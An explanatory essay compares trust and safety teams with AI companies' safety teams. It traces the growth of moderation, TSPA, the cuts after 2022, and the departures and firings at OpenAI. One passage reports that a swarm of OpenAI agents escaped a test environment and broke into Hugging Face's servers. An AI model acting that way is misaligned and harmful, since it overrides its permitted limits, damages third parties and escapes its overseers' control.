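# The trust and safety profession as a precedent for AI safety teams

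## How content moderation became a profession

Trust and safety staff at online companies write and enforce rules on what users may post and do, and work to prevent abuse. They gained a professional association in 2020, and many lost their jobs in cuts that began in late 2022. AI companies have meanwhile hired safety teams, under various names, to study, test for or reduce the harm their models could do. People compare the two groups because both are paid by the companies whose products they try to restrain, and because they deal with similar problems. *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* (Vykhrest, 2025) draws on a career that included TikTok's safety teams to argue that AI companies are running into problems trust and safety staff spent two decades learning to handle, while the two communities rarely talk to each other. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie,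 Shaw and colleagues, 2024), an essay by four Microsoft researchers, describes the way companies test AI models as a repeat of the early years of social media moderation.

### What the staff do

Outsiders mostly know trust and safety through content moderation, which means reviewing users' posts and deciding whether to remove, label or limit them, but this is only one part of the field. *Introduction to Trust and Safety*, a draft textbook by Stamos, Grossman and Pfefferkorn used at Stanford, distinguishes the field from information security. Trust and safety staff deal with harm from products that are working as their engineers intended, such as when a user sends a threatening message, while information security covers cases where someone makes a system do something its engineers never intended, such as when a hacker extracts private records from a company's database.

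Established companies divide trust and safety work among several departments. *Key Elements of a Trust & Safety Team*, part of a curriculum from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), describes policy staff who write the rules and operations staff who apply them day to day. Engineers build the review tools. Researchers and data analysts measure how much abuse users encounter, and a legal or law-enforcement response team handles requests from the police.

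Stamos and colleagues use an invented app that is about to add short videos to show how moderators work with people in many other roles. Policy staff review the plan, foresee that child traffickers could advertise in the new format, and write guidelines for it. Operations staff train thousands of reviewers. The chief executive has tied the launch to an investor call, so the feature launches before the safety staff feel ready. During a routine quality check, an operations manager notices a dozen seemingly unrelated accounts posting similar videos of children dancing. An investigator traces the accounts to a single phone and finds messages that discuss a price. A company lawyer then files the report that US law requires and contacts the FBI, and the staff afterwards rewrite the guidelines that had let the videos through.

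Companies outsource most content moderation. Barrett (2020), in *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, put the number of people reviewing content at 15,000 for Facebook and Instagram, about 10,000 for YouTube and other Google products, and about 1,500 for Twitter. Outside vendors, with offices in countries such as the Philippines, India, Ireland and Kenya, employed the overwhelming majority of Facebook's reviewers. Vendors cost less, and a platform can add contract workers quickly without having to lay them off later. Sarah Roberts, a scholar of moderation whom Barrett interviewed, added a third motive, "plausible deniability". *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) reports that a typical contract moderator reviews hundreds of items a day for low wages and has seconds to decide on each.

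The split means that simple statements about "the profession" can mislead. Shulruff and Menking (2026), in *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, an interview study of 47 practitioners, write that most trust and safety professionals are not content moderators. That may well be true of the mid-level and managerial employees they set out to study, but it looks doubtful for the workforce as a whole. Lev-Ram (2018), in *Why Thousands of Human Moderators Won't Fix Toxic Content on Social Media*, reported that 7,500 of the 10,000 people Facebook had working on safety and security in March 2018 were moderators.

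### From fraud desks to a workforce of thousands

Before the early 2000s, almost no technology company had a dedicated trust and safety team, according to TSPA's *The Evolution of Trust & Safety*. Site owners and volunteer administrators removed comments and blocked troublemakers at their own discretion, and the more systematic efforts were aimed at spam. The origin of the phrase "trust and safety" is unknown, as Blackwell notes, but online commerce companies adopted it early. Cryst, Grossman and colleagues, in *Introducing the Journal of Online Trust and Safety*, name the auction site eBay as a prominent early user and cite a 1999 press release announcing its "SafeHarbor trust and safety program", which included escrow services and customer support. In 2002 eBay put a former federal prosecutor in charge of a team that tried to catch fraud before the buyer's money reached the seller.

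By then Congress had passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects online services from liability for what their users post and leaves them free to moderate it. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 required companies to set up formal procedures for handling complaints about infringing material, and the European Union's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 protected hosts only if they removed illegal content promptly once they knew of it. Many companies set up their teams partly to comply with such laws, which helps explain why trust and safety still sits close to the legal department in some of them.

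Social media changed how much content needed moderating and what kind it was. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter began moderating soon after they launched, between 2004 and 2006, and at first employees handled offensive posts much as they handled forgotten passwords. Gillespie and colleagues recall that the working rule was "Feel bad? Take it down." Written standards came later, usually after something had gone wrong. Maxim, Parecki and Cornett write in *How to Build a Trust and Safety Team In a Year* that trust and safety teams "are most often born in a crisis", and they describe their own team at the video-meeting company Zoom. In early 2020 one customer support specialist, with help from a manager, handled most of Zoom's abuse reports. When the pandemic began, strangers broke into online classrooms and church services, and the company froze new features for 90 days. It filled a new team with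 people from marketing, support and legal, most of whom had never done such work. Two years later the team had 27 core members and about 35 specialists in other departments.

For the largest platforms, the crisis was the 2016 US election. In September 2017 Facebook disclosed that a Russian organisation had used hundreds of fake accounts and spent about $100,000 on advertising on the platform. Facebook, which had 25,105 employees in total, then promised to double its 10,000 safety and security workers by the end of 2018, partly by using contractors. YouTube planned to have more than 10,000. Even 20,000 people came to roughly one for every 100,000 accounts, and Lev-Ram expected the industry to treat them as a temporary measure until software could take over. The workforce nevertheless grew for some years, and Blackwell cites 40,000 for Meta, Facebook's parent company.

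### The association and what grew up around it

A workforce of that size had almost nowhere to meet until the law professor Eric Goldman organized a conference for a different purpose. In *A Pre-History of the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA)*, Goldman recalls reading a draft bill in 2017, later the US sex-trafficking law FOSTA, and concluding that its drafters had no idea how companies moderated content. In response, Goldman brought a dozen companies to Santa Clara University in February 2018 to present facts and figures about their operations on the record. Arranging the conference took ten months and more than a hundred phone calls. Over 200 people came, and Goldman noticed how much they enjoyed meeting one another. More conferences followed in Washington and New York that year and in Brussels in February 2019. An existing professional association considered serving this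 market but decided not to pursue it immediately, so Goldman started a new one with Clara Tsao, who had worked on moderation in government, and Adelin Cai, formerly of Pinterest. Tsao incorporated TSPA in November 2019, and the founders launched it in June 2020 together with the Trust & Safety Foundation, a sister body for research and public education.

TSPA is a non-profit membership body under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, the category for business and professional associations. The launch announcement, *New organizations dedicated to online trust and safety*, by Cai and four fellow directors, names twelve founding supporters:

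- Airbnb, Automattic, Cloudflare and Facebook
- Google, Match Group, Omidyar Network and Pinterest
- Postmates, Slack, Twitter and the Wikimedia Foundation

The corporate sponsors committed money for three years. The foundation started with $2 million from Cognizant, an outsourcing firm that manages moderation for platforms. Neither TSPA nor the foundation lobbies for anyone. This stops sponsors from using TSPA to speak for them, and also keeps TSPA out of debates over laws that affect its members' work.

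TSPA members get a job board, mentoring, workshops, a private discussion space and, since 2025, a pay survey. Volunteers wrote the training curriculum, which dates from 2021 and is open to anyone. When an employer signs up as a corporate supporter, its whole trust and safety staff become members, and a worker who leaves keeps the membership until the year runs out. In 2022, TSPA opened membership to people joining without their employer, who pay $250 a year in rich countries and $100 elsewhere.

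A journal and a conference soon followed. The Stanford Internet Observatory, a university research group, published the first issue of the *Journal of Online Trust and Safety* on 28 October 2021. Its editors wanted to bring research scattered across many disciplines into one open-access journal, and hoped that practitioners would write for it as well as read it. TSPA held its first conference, TrustCon, in Palo Alto in September 2022. According to TSPA's *TrustCon 2022 Recap* (2022), nearly 800 people from over 200 companies took part, in person or online. The fifth TrustCon, in 2026, drew more than 1,350 people from nearly 450 companies, about the same attendance as in 2024 and 2025.

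### Whether it is a profession

Professionalization is the process by which an occupation gains shared training, standards, associations and some control over its own work. Trust and safety has an association and optional training materials. Standards are starting to appear too, and Shulruff and Menking note that an international standard adopted the term "trust and safety" in 2025. They still hesitate to call the field a profession. It "requires no formal education, training, or licenses", they write, although the association, the glossaries and new university courses have blurred the line between occupation and profession. Of their 47 interviewees, 27 volunteered what they had studied: eight named political science, six social work or psychology, five computer science, four law, and the rest subjects in the humanities and media.

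Doctors need a licence to practise and can lose it for misconduct, but TSPA issues no licence and has no ethics code that it could enforce by barring someone from the work. Nor does it bargain with employers. It admits people based on their current job or, if they are out of work, their intention to find another one in the field, and a staff member checks applications against LinkedIn. Its independence is also limited, because by the end of 2024 more than 35 corporate supporters were paying its staff's salaries, as the director acknowledged in *Cheers to Another Year* (2024).

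As a profession, trust and safety is weakest in the control its workers have over their work. Shulruff and Menking's interviewees said they had responsibility but limited autonomy. Alex Stamos, Facebook's chief security officer in 2017, describes an extreme case in the textbook. Stamos told the board's audit committee that the company had probably not found all of the Russian activity. The next day Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, berated Stamos in front of more than twenty colleagues for blindsiding her. This is only Stamos's account, but the dispute involved no outside professional duty of the kind an auditor or physician could have cited.

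Size matters here too, since an association speaks with more weight if most practitioners belong to it. TSPA reported a little over 2,000 active members in December 2024. On its *About Us* page, which carries no date, it puts the number of practitioners worldwide at more than 100,000, a figure Blackwell was already citing in 2025. Dividing the one by the other gives:

2,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.02, or about 2%

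Both numbers are uncertain. The larger is an estimate with no published method, and it covers content review and moderation as well as policy, tool-building, analytics, legal compliance and machine learning. If three quarters of those people were moderators, as at Facebook in 2018, and no moderators had joined TSPA, its 2,000 members would make up 8% of the remaining 25,000. The membership figure is also two years old. TSPA added 544 members in roughly the first half of 2025, which would raise its share of the whole workforce to about 2.5% if nobody had left. Under any of these assumptions, the great majority of practitioners are outside the association.

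### The AI counterparts

Four kinds of work in AI companies can be compared to trust and safety work. Alignment researchers try to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. Staff who assess catastrophic risk test whether a model could help someone build a weapon or mount a serious cyberattack, or could escape human control. Product safeguard teams write usage rules, build filters and act against abusive accounts. Red teams deliberately try to make an AI system behave harmfully so that colleagues can find and fix the faults. The US military coined the term for soldiers who played the enemy in exercises, and computer security specialists adopted it before AI companies did.

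Of the work AI safety teams do, product safeguards most resemble trust and safety, since both involve rules, detection tools and abusive users. People already move between the two. Magid (2026) found in *TrustCon Explores Trust and Safety in the Age of AI* that many of that year's attendees were working on making AI platforms safer. Stanford's trust and safety course now includes lectures on AI safety.

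Red-teaming for harmful content also resembles content moderation. Gillespie and colleagues point out that red-teamers and moderators have very similar lists of concerns, such as hate speech, self-harm, child abuse and terrorism, and that companies have again turned to contingent labour. Anthropic enlisted several hundred untrained crowdworkers for an early project. When OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4 before its release in 2023, they came mainly from trust and safety and from cybersecurity. The psychological strain is similar too. In *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red teams, workers said that their employers failed to acknowledge the toll of evaluating harmful material, and one described managers gradually replacing men with women on the testing of pornographic content. Unlike moderators, who judge what strangers have posted, red-teamers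 first have to get the model to produce the material.

Catastrophic-risk assessment has less in common with trust and safety. Risk assessors think about adversaries, as a platform's investigators do, but the disasters they worry about have mostly not happened, whereas Facebook's moderators had more than three million reported items a day to learn from. Alignment research has even less in common with trust and safety, because it starts from the possibility that the product itself may not do what its makers intended, rather than from a person misusing a product that works. Vykhrest, who wants AI companies to borrow heavily from platform experience, accepts that alignment is a new technical problem.

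## Why platforms cut trust and safety staff after 2022

Twitter's cuts are the best documented, because a regulator made the company count its staff. Elon Musk took over Twitter in late October 2022. The following June, Australia's eSafety Commissioner, who enforces the country's online safety law, sent its new owner, X Corp., a legal notice asking what it was doing about online hate and how many people it had for the job. eSafety's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024) gives the company's answers for the day before the takeover and for the end of the following May:

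| Staff worldwide | 27 October 2022 | 31 May 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trust and safety staff, including contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 | −30% |
| Trust and safety engineers | 279 | 55 | −80% |
| Public policy staff | 68 | 15 | −78% |
| Moderators on Twitter's own payroll | 107 | 51 | −52% |
| Moderators on contract | 2,613 | 2,305 | −12% |

For trust and safety staff as a whole, the loss works out as:

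(4,062 − 2,849) ÷ 4,062 = 0.299, or about 30%

eSafety rounded this figure up to "a third" in the text of its press release, *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*, but gave it as 30% in the list of key findings.

Twitter lost 80% of its safety engineers (224 people), who build the tools for finding posts to review, but only 12% of its contract moderators (308 people), who judge individual posts.

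The rows do not add up to one workforce. For the Asia-Pacific region, the same table lists 111 trust and safety staff and 2,053 moderators, so X Corp. cannot have counted all its moderators there as trust and safety staff. The company supplied every figure itself, and the Commissioner ruled that its response did not comply with the notice because several answers were wrong, irrelevant or badly incomplete at the deadline. X Corp. corrected some of them later.

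Twitter responded more slowly to users' reports of hateful conduct over the same months. The median response time rose from 10 to 12 hours for tweets and from 16 to 28 hours for direct messages. The share of these reports that Twitter upheld fell slightly, from 0.86% before the takeover to 0.75% after.

Twitter's loss of 80% of its safety engineers looks like part of a company-wide reduction, not an attack on safety work. Blackwell writes that Musk immediately cut the whole workforce in half, and an article in the Columbia Journalism Review puts the cut at 80%. Trust and safety as a whole lost a smaller share of its staff than the company did by either estimate, and the safety engineers lost about the same share as the company by the higher one. The comparison is rough because the trust and safety count includes contractors and the company-wide figures may not.

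### Cuts and rule changes at other companies

Meta, Amazon and Google's parent Alphabet followed with their own cuts, according to the same article. Press reports seldom separate safety staff from other laid-off workers. UW News (2025) reports more than 500,000 layoffs in the technology industry between 2022 and 2024, including 10,000 at Microsoft and 27,000 at Amazon.

Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, is chief research officer of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit whose members work in trust and safety. In the podcast discussion *Considering Trust and Safety's Past, Present, and Future* (Jackson, 2025), Allen said he had little data to suggest that the layoffs hit trust and safety especially hard. The exceptions he named were Meta's partnership teams and its user researchers, who ran surveys and focus groups about people's bad experiences on the platform. He took the loss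 of the researchers as a sign that companies no longer wanted to ask users about those experiences.

According to Allen, Facebook also began cutting back well before the industry's layoffs. In early 2021 the company reorganised its civic integrity team and told about half the members that it had no more integrity jobs for them.

Companies can also shrink safety work by changing the rules. In January 2025, shortly before Donald Trump's second inauguration, Meta announced that it would end third-party fact-checking, move trust and safety teams from California to Texas, and cut back the automatic detection and demotion of posts. It also added policy exceptions allowing some hate speech against women, immigrants and transgender people, as the journalist Casey Newton reported in Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025). The 5Rights Foundation, a children's rights group,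 says that Meta did not seek input from its own teams on the changes. Google followed more quietly and appeared to retreat from fact-checking, according to Jackson (2025), in *A Realist Perspective on Trust & Safety*. Jackson points out that being good at detecting hate speech hardly matters once a company's rules permit that speech.

Since late 2024, cuts have increasingly come with automation. TikTok laid off hundreds of people that October, many of them in Malaysia, as it moved towards AI moderation, and began a further round across Asia, Europe, the Middle East and Africa in February 2025. Ascott (2025), in *TikTok Slashes Trust And Safety Team*, carries a Reuters report that could not establish how many of TikTok's 40,000 trust and safety workers lost their jobs. The cuts went on in 2026:

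- In July, TikTok cut trust and safety jobs in Singapore, and media reports told of losses in Malaysia, Indonesia and Europe too, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026).
- In August, Israel (2026), in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, reported that layoffs in Ireland and Spain affected hundreds of workers, while the platforms turned to AI and moved part of the work elsewhere.
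- The same month brought news that TikTok would close its Nashville office, with 250 jobs, some of them in moderation, as Hutchinson (2026), in *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees*, reported.
- By November, dismissed moderators were fighting back, according to Elton (2026), in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*.

Meta is making the same shift. In May 2026 it announced 8,000 job cuts, including some on its integrity teams, according to *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* by the Association for Progressive Communications (APC). A month later Meta said that AI already did half of its content review and would do more by the end of the year. Hutchinson (2026) is headlined *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, but APC applies the 90% figure to moderation work rather than staff. If AI made the easiest 90% of decisions,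 a company could still need far more than a tenth of its reviewers for the rest.

*Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the *Guardian*'s report that November of "skeleton teams" at Meta, some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their people. Employees complained that the AI systems misread nuance, particularly in languages other than English. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) records Meta's reply that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. Both sides could be right, because an average over all posts can improve while decisions in less widely used languages get worse.

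### Executives and the value of the work

Many practitioners think executives cut trust and safety because they did not value it. The work costs money now, and its benefit is the harm it prevents. Eissfeldt, who ran trust and safety at the Wikimedia Foundation, and Mukherjee, who led trust and safety research at Google, make this point in *Evaluating the Forces Shaping the Trust & Safety Industry* (2023). They call such teams cost centres, whose rules can also slow a product's growth, and write that preventive work is hard to credit because outsiders do not see it. When budgets tighten, a team that cannot show its effect on revenue or brand is at risk of cuts.

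Blackwell heard much the same in workshops with 33 moderation professionals from companies, universities and non-profits. A Google data scientist said that users see wrong decisions at once when a platform moderates badly, but the damage from moderating too little appears slowly and is harder to measure, so managers drift towards doing less. A former Facebook product manager said that anything the company introduced to reduce harm also reduced engagement, a measure that affected its share price.

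For *The End of Trust and Safety?* (2025), Moran and colleagues interviewed 20 practitioners after the layoffs had begun. One interviewee, quoted by Jackson, suspected companies of testing "how little moderation they can do". Another said of a chief executive that maximising shareholder value was "almost his only job". The interviewees blamed both political pressure and changed priorities among company leaders, so the study does not favour either cause.

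The companies probably did not have to make the cuts. Jackson (2025) observes in *Is Trust & Safety Dead, or Just Evolving?* that their "stupendous" spending on AI suggests they were never that short of money. Twitter's example may also have made cutting look safer. Katie Paul of the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, said in an article carried by Recruiting News Network that Twitter's early move "provided cover" for the others. X lost users and advertisers, but by mid-2025 Jackson saw some evidence that advertisers were coming back, and Meta's shares had hit a record high after its January rule changes.

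Low esteem for the work is probably part of the reason for the cuts, but it cannot be the whole reason. Blackwell held the workshops in June and July 2022, months before Musk took over Twitter, so the participants were describing neglect when their teams were still large. If executives had always undervalued the work, something else must explain why they hired tens of thousands of people and then began to cut. One participant, the former Facebook and Twitter researcher Matthew Katsaros, hinted at a less damning motive by saying that Facebook had spent billions on moderation and that it was unclear whether the problem had got any better.

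### Political pressure

Jackson puts more weight on politics. For years critics had pressed platforms to moderate faster and better, and the American right responded with accusations of anti-conservative bias, for which Jackson sees little evidence. Musk and Jim Jordan, a Republican congressman, led a campaign of lawsuits, congressional inquiries and threats. Jackson says that after the 2024 election, technology executives either gave in or saw an opportunity.

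Some of them may have wanted one. In 2020, Facebook employees were pressing the company to act on a post by Trump about the Black Lives Matter protests, and Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, told Trump on the phone, "I have a staff problem." Two years later, many of those employees had lost their jobs. Newton likewise says conservative pressure played an "enormous role", and believes Meta wrote its hate-speech exceptions to win Trump's favour.

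Trust and safety workers also received death and rape threats after journalists published the "Twitter Files", internal company documents that Musk had given them. Some workers had to flee their homes because strangers had posted their private details. According to an article in Tech Policy Press, the Trump administration has barred H-1B visas, the US permit for skilled foreign workers, for people involved in "censorship". The measure dates from Trump's second term, so it cannot have caused layoffs that began in 2022, but it does give foreign staff a reason to avoid the field.

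Politics explains Meta's January 2025 rule changes very well, since both their timing and their content fit a political motive. It explains the layoffs of 2022 and 2023 less well, because those happened across the whole industry as a stock market boom ended. US politics also doesn't obviously explain TikTok's cuts in Malaysia.

Staff cuts can also make platforms more vulnerable to political pressure. Allen recalls that Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, threatened before an election to switch off platforms that did not remove his political opponents. Twitter had just laid off the employees who might have negotiated a better outcome, and it complied.

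### From safety work to compliance work

Citron and Waldman (2026) argue in *The Evolution of Trust and Safety* that the field is changing, not collapsing. Both are law professors; Citron advised technology companies for years, while Waldman studied from outside how such companies turn legal requirements into routine procedures. They accept that companies have fired safety staff and removed protections, but argue that in the work that remains, paperwork has replaced joint efforts to make platforms safer.

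The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 requires platforms to be more open about moderation and to undergo risk audits. *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform* (Keller, 2024) describes trust and safety operations as "run like factories and audited like investment banks".

On the podcast, Waldman explained how this happens, drawing on the sociologist Lauren Edelman. A company's lawyers turn a statute into memos and policies, product managers turn those into plans, and engineers turn the plans into code. Each group interprets the duty in its own professional language, so its meaning shifts along the way. Meanwhile, a single department takes over a problem that designers, product managers and policy staff used to share. Waldman thinks this would have done damage even if nobody had lost a job, so he finds cost-cutting an insufficient explanation.

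Workers' accounts give the thesis some support. At TrustCon in 2025, they told Newton that their jobs had mostly stayed the same, and that they were busy with age checks and systems to detect grooming because new laws required them. Newton adds that companies turned their attention to the EU and "could simply relax" in the United States, where the law requires much less.

Jackson argues that the harms people blame on the field's decline, such as AI spam, non-consensual nudity and violent hate speech, happen because companies do not fear the consequences, not because of a culture of compliance, as Citron and Waldman suggest. Jackson also says most of their article leaves out politics, although social pressure and the threat of regulation led to many of the field's best achievements. On the podcast, Jackson asked why legal compliance should be the most companies do rather than the least.

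Waldman answered that compliance does not always mean doing the minimum, since much depends on how lawyers, managers and engineers see their jobs. He also warned that blaming Trump and Musk would make a long trend look like an aberration. But he conceded that Jackson's reply was fair when Jackson insisted that nobody could explain events since January 2025 without the political fights before them.

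In Platformer's *Trust and safety workers on why they're not speaking out* (2025), a worker at a large platform agreed with Jackson about the law. The worker wrote that the DSA raises minimum standards without limiting how far platforms can exceed them, and that the idealism whose loss Newton regretted "did not work". The layoffs in Ireland and Spain complicate that defence, because moderators there lost their jobs even though the DSA applies in both countries. The layoffs are more consistent with Citron and Waldman's argument, since a company may be able to document its procedures fully with far fewer people. We cannot tell from the layoffs alone whether European users are less safe.

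### The charge of silence

Newton went to TrustCon in July 2025 after waiting more than half a year for a leader in the field to resign in protest, write an op-ed or speak on the record about the retreat. None had, and Newton wrote that this looked to outsiders like "unilateral surrender". Workers there said they feared for their safety and their jobs, and had never expected much of their employers. Charlotte Willner, executive director of the professional association TSPA, gave a different reason for the silence: "The entire point of this industry is that nobody is supposed to see you."

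The column drew dozens of replies, some of them furious, and Newton published the objections. Several readers thought he was blaming subordinates for decisions that top executives had made. Others feared that workers who spoke out might lose their jobs and never find another, because the industry was shrinking and the biggest platforms were adopting similar policies. Some doubted that speaking out would change anything. Chris Roberts, a trust and safety leader, argued that the work can succeed only behind the scenes, through enforcement guidance and internal advocacy. One reader described websites that publish the personal details of people who speak out, and said that government agencies use these sites to choose targets.

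Some employees who kept quiet in public did not go along with the changes. Workers told Newton of colleagues who had resigned, taken medical leave for burnout, done the bare minimum, or discreetly obstructed attempts to sideline their teams.

### Telling the explanations apart

Fear also limits who will take part in research. Some people interviewed for the Columbia Journalism Review article withdrew after the Twitter Files, and the article is based on six interviews. Blackwell approached industry participants through existing relationships to protect them, and only one of the 16 who agreed to be named was working for a major technology company at the time. Such studies can show how staff experienced their work, which arguments they lost and where projects stalled, but not how common those experiences are. They also cannot establish why executives acted, since staff know only what executives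 told them or let slip. People who thought their team was too big, or who approved of the new rules, may also be less keen to volunteer.

Better evidence would include headcounts by function on fixed dates, like those the Australian regulator got from X Corp., for other platforms too. It would also include each company's total job losses. If safety teams shrank faster than other departments that bring in no revenue, that would support the view that executives valued them less. If political pressure drove the cuts, teams working on misinformation and hate speech should have lost more people than teams fighting fraud or child abuse. Child-safety laws would produce some of the same pattern, so researchers would need to compare countries with and without such laws. Citron and Waldman's account implies that audit and reporting jobs grew while product and user research shrank. Allen's report about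 Meta's user researchers is consistent with the decline in research, but it covers only one company and doesn't show whether audit and reporting jobs grew.

Dated internal documents would be the most useful evidence of the companies' motives. For example, if Meta had a plan from before November 2024 to relax its hate-speech rules, that would count against the view that it relaxed them to please an incoming president.

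## Whether AI companies' safety teams are following the same path

Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned in February 2026 over the company's decision to show advertisements in ChatGPT. She compared OpenAI's course to Facebook's and, as Tech Brew (2026) reported, warned that its new business "creates strong incentives to override its own rules". The broader claim is that AI safety teams are following the same path as trust and safety teams. A company hires people to restrain its product while the public is worried, then closes, merges or overrules their teams when they interfere with sales. Defenders of the companies reply that the companies have mostly moved safety staff rather than dismissed them, and that safety work does more good as part of model development than in a separate team.

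### Closures, mergers and firings at OpenAI

In 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to prevent long-term disaster from advanced AI, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. Lawfare notes that this was a significant promise because computing is OpenAI's main expense. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. OpenAI dissolved the team and said it was redistributing the work across the company. Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute", and Fortune (2024) quotes his complaint that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

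According to Lawfare, the best explanation was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. Leike's complaint that the team had lost arguments over resources supports only a weaker claim. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that OpenAI's leaders responded that they were not sure when new models would be safe enough to release, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines".

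Other safety staff were leaving too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had worked on the safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks) and that about 16 remained by August 2024:

(30 − 16) ÷ 30 = 0.47, or about 47%

That is a bigger share than Twitter lost, but the group was tiny, and most of these people seem to have resigned. Kokotajlo could not speak for all of them but suspected they shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks. The count is one former employee's estimate and is now more than two years old.

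Publishing was also an issue when Miles Brundage resigned in October 2024 and OpenAI closed the AGI Readiness team he had led. He wrote in a post that the company had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research (Fortune, 2024). He also thought people dismissed warnings from inside the industry as hype. He left on good terms, and listed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, among those who had commented on a draft of the post.

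A month earlier OpenAI had created a team called Mission Alignment to promote its stated mission that AGI should benefit all of humanity. By February 2026 it had disbanded the team, moved the seven employees elsewhere and made the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Mission Alignment had a different job from Superalignment, which researched how to control future AI, though some coverage calls it Superalignment's successor.

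The next changes, in July 2026, affected people who test models. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, left, and the company put safety and research under one executive, Mia Glaese. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* also reports critics' view that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay a product.

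That same month OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In August the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team."

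Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the two accounts overlap a good deal. In both, senior staff in existing teams take charge of separate subjects, such as biological risk and cyberattacks, and nobody appears to have lost a job. OpenAI added that these people all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The dispute is therefore partly over whether several specialists with the same boss still count as a team. Constantin worries that no single team now sees all the risks together.

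On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three safety staff: researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and program manager Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) quotes a company statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

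The three tell it differently:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He says OpenAI told him, orally, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, which was his job.
- Wang says the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.
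- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable, meaning that people can follow a model's reasoning and catch bad behaviour. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above its near-term interests.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni also deny leaking a story to the press about a less monitorable model design. Outsiders cannot settle the matter while OpenAI keeps its evidence private. Both sides may be telling the truth as they see it, because according to the letter, the company was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way. The three said the firings had left former colleagues afraid to speak. They also feared that OpenAI would use the episode to drop METR, but in November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*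 announced embedded assessments by four outside bodies, including METR.

OpenAI fired two AI safety researchers in 2024 over alleged leaks (The Decoder, *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*). In February 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed a safety executive who had opposed the release of AI erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false" (KFGO, *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*).

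David Robinson chose to leave OpenAI after three and a half years, during which he led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, Robinson called his former colleagues smart and hard-working but wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care it needs. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning stop one human mistake from causing a disaster. According to Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026), OpenAI answered that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. These measures alone may not satisfy Robinson, because he blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule.

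### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic has lost safety staff too. Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research team, resigned on 9 February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that Sharma gave no specific reason but wrote of having seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Fortune (2026) reported that another Anthropic researcher quit in September and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Neither resignation shows that Anthropic closed or shrank a team. Resignations are also a poor measure of a team because journalists cover safety researchers who quit but seldom those who are hired.

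News reports from that February also mention two co-founders who left xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Both posted amicable farewells, and the reports do not describe either as safety staff, so their departures do not belong in this record.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published policies on severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts them among nine companies that set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company promises stronger safeguards. It also notes that xAI relies heavily on benchmark scores to judge its models. A published threshold commits a company to testing, but it doesn't show how many people do the tests or whether managers listen to them. The claim that the whole industry is following the same path as trust and safety therefore rests mostly on evidence from OpenAI.

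### Headcount, independence and power to delay

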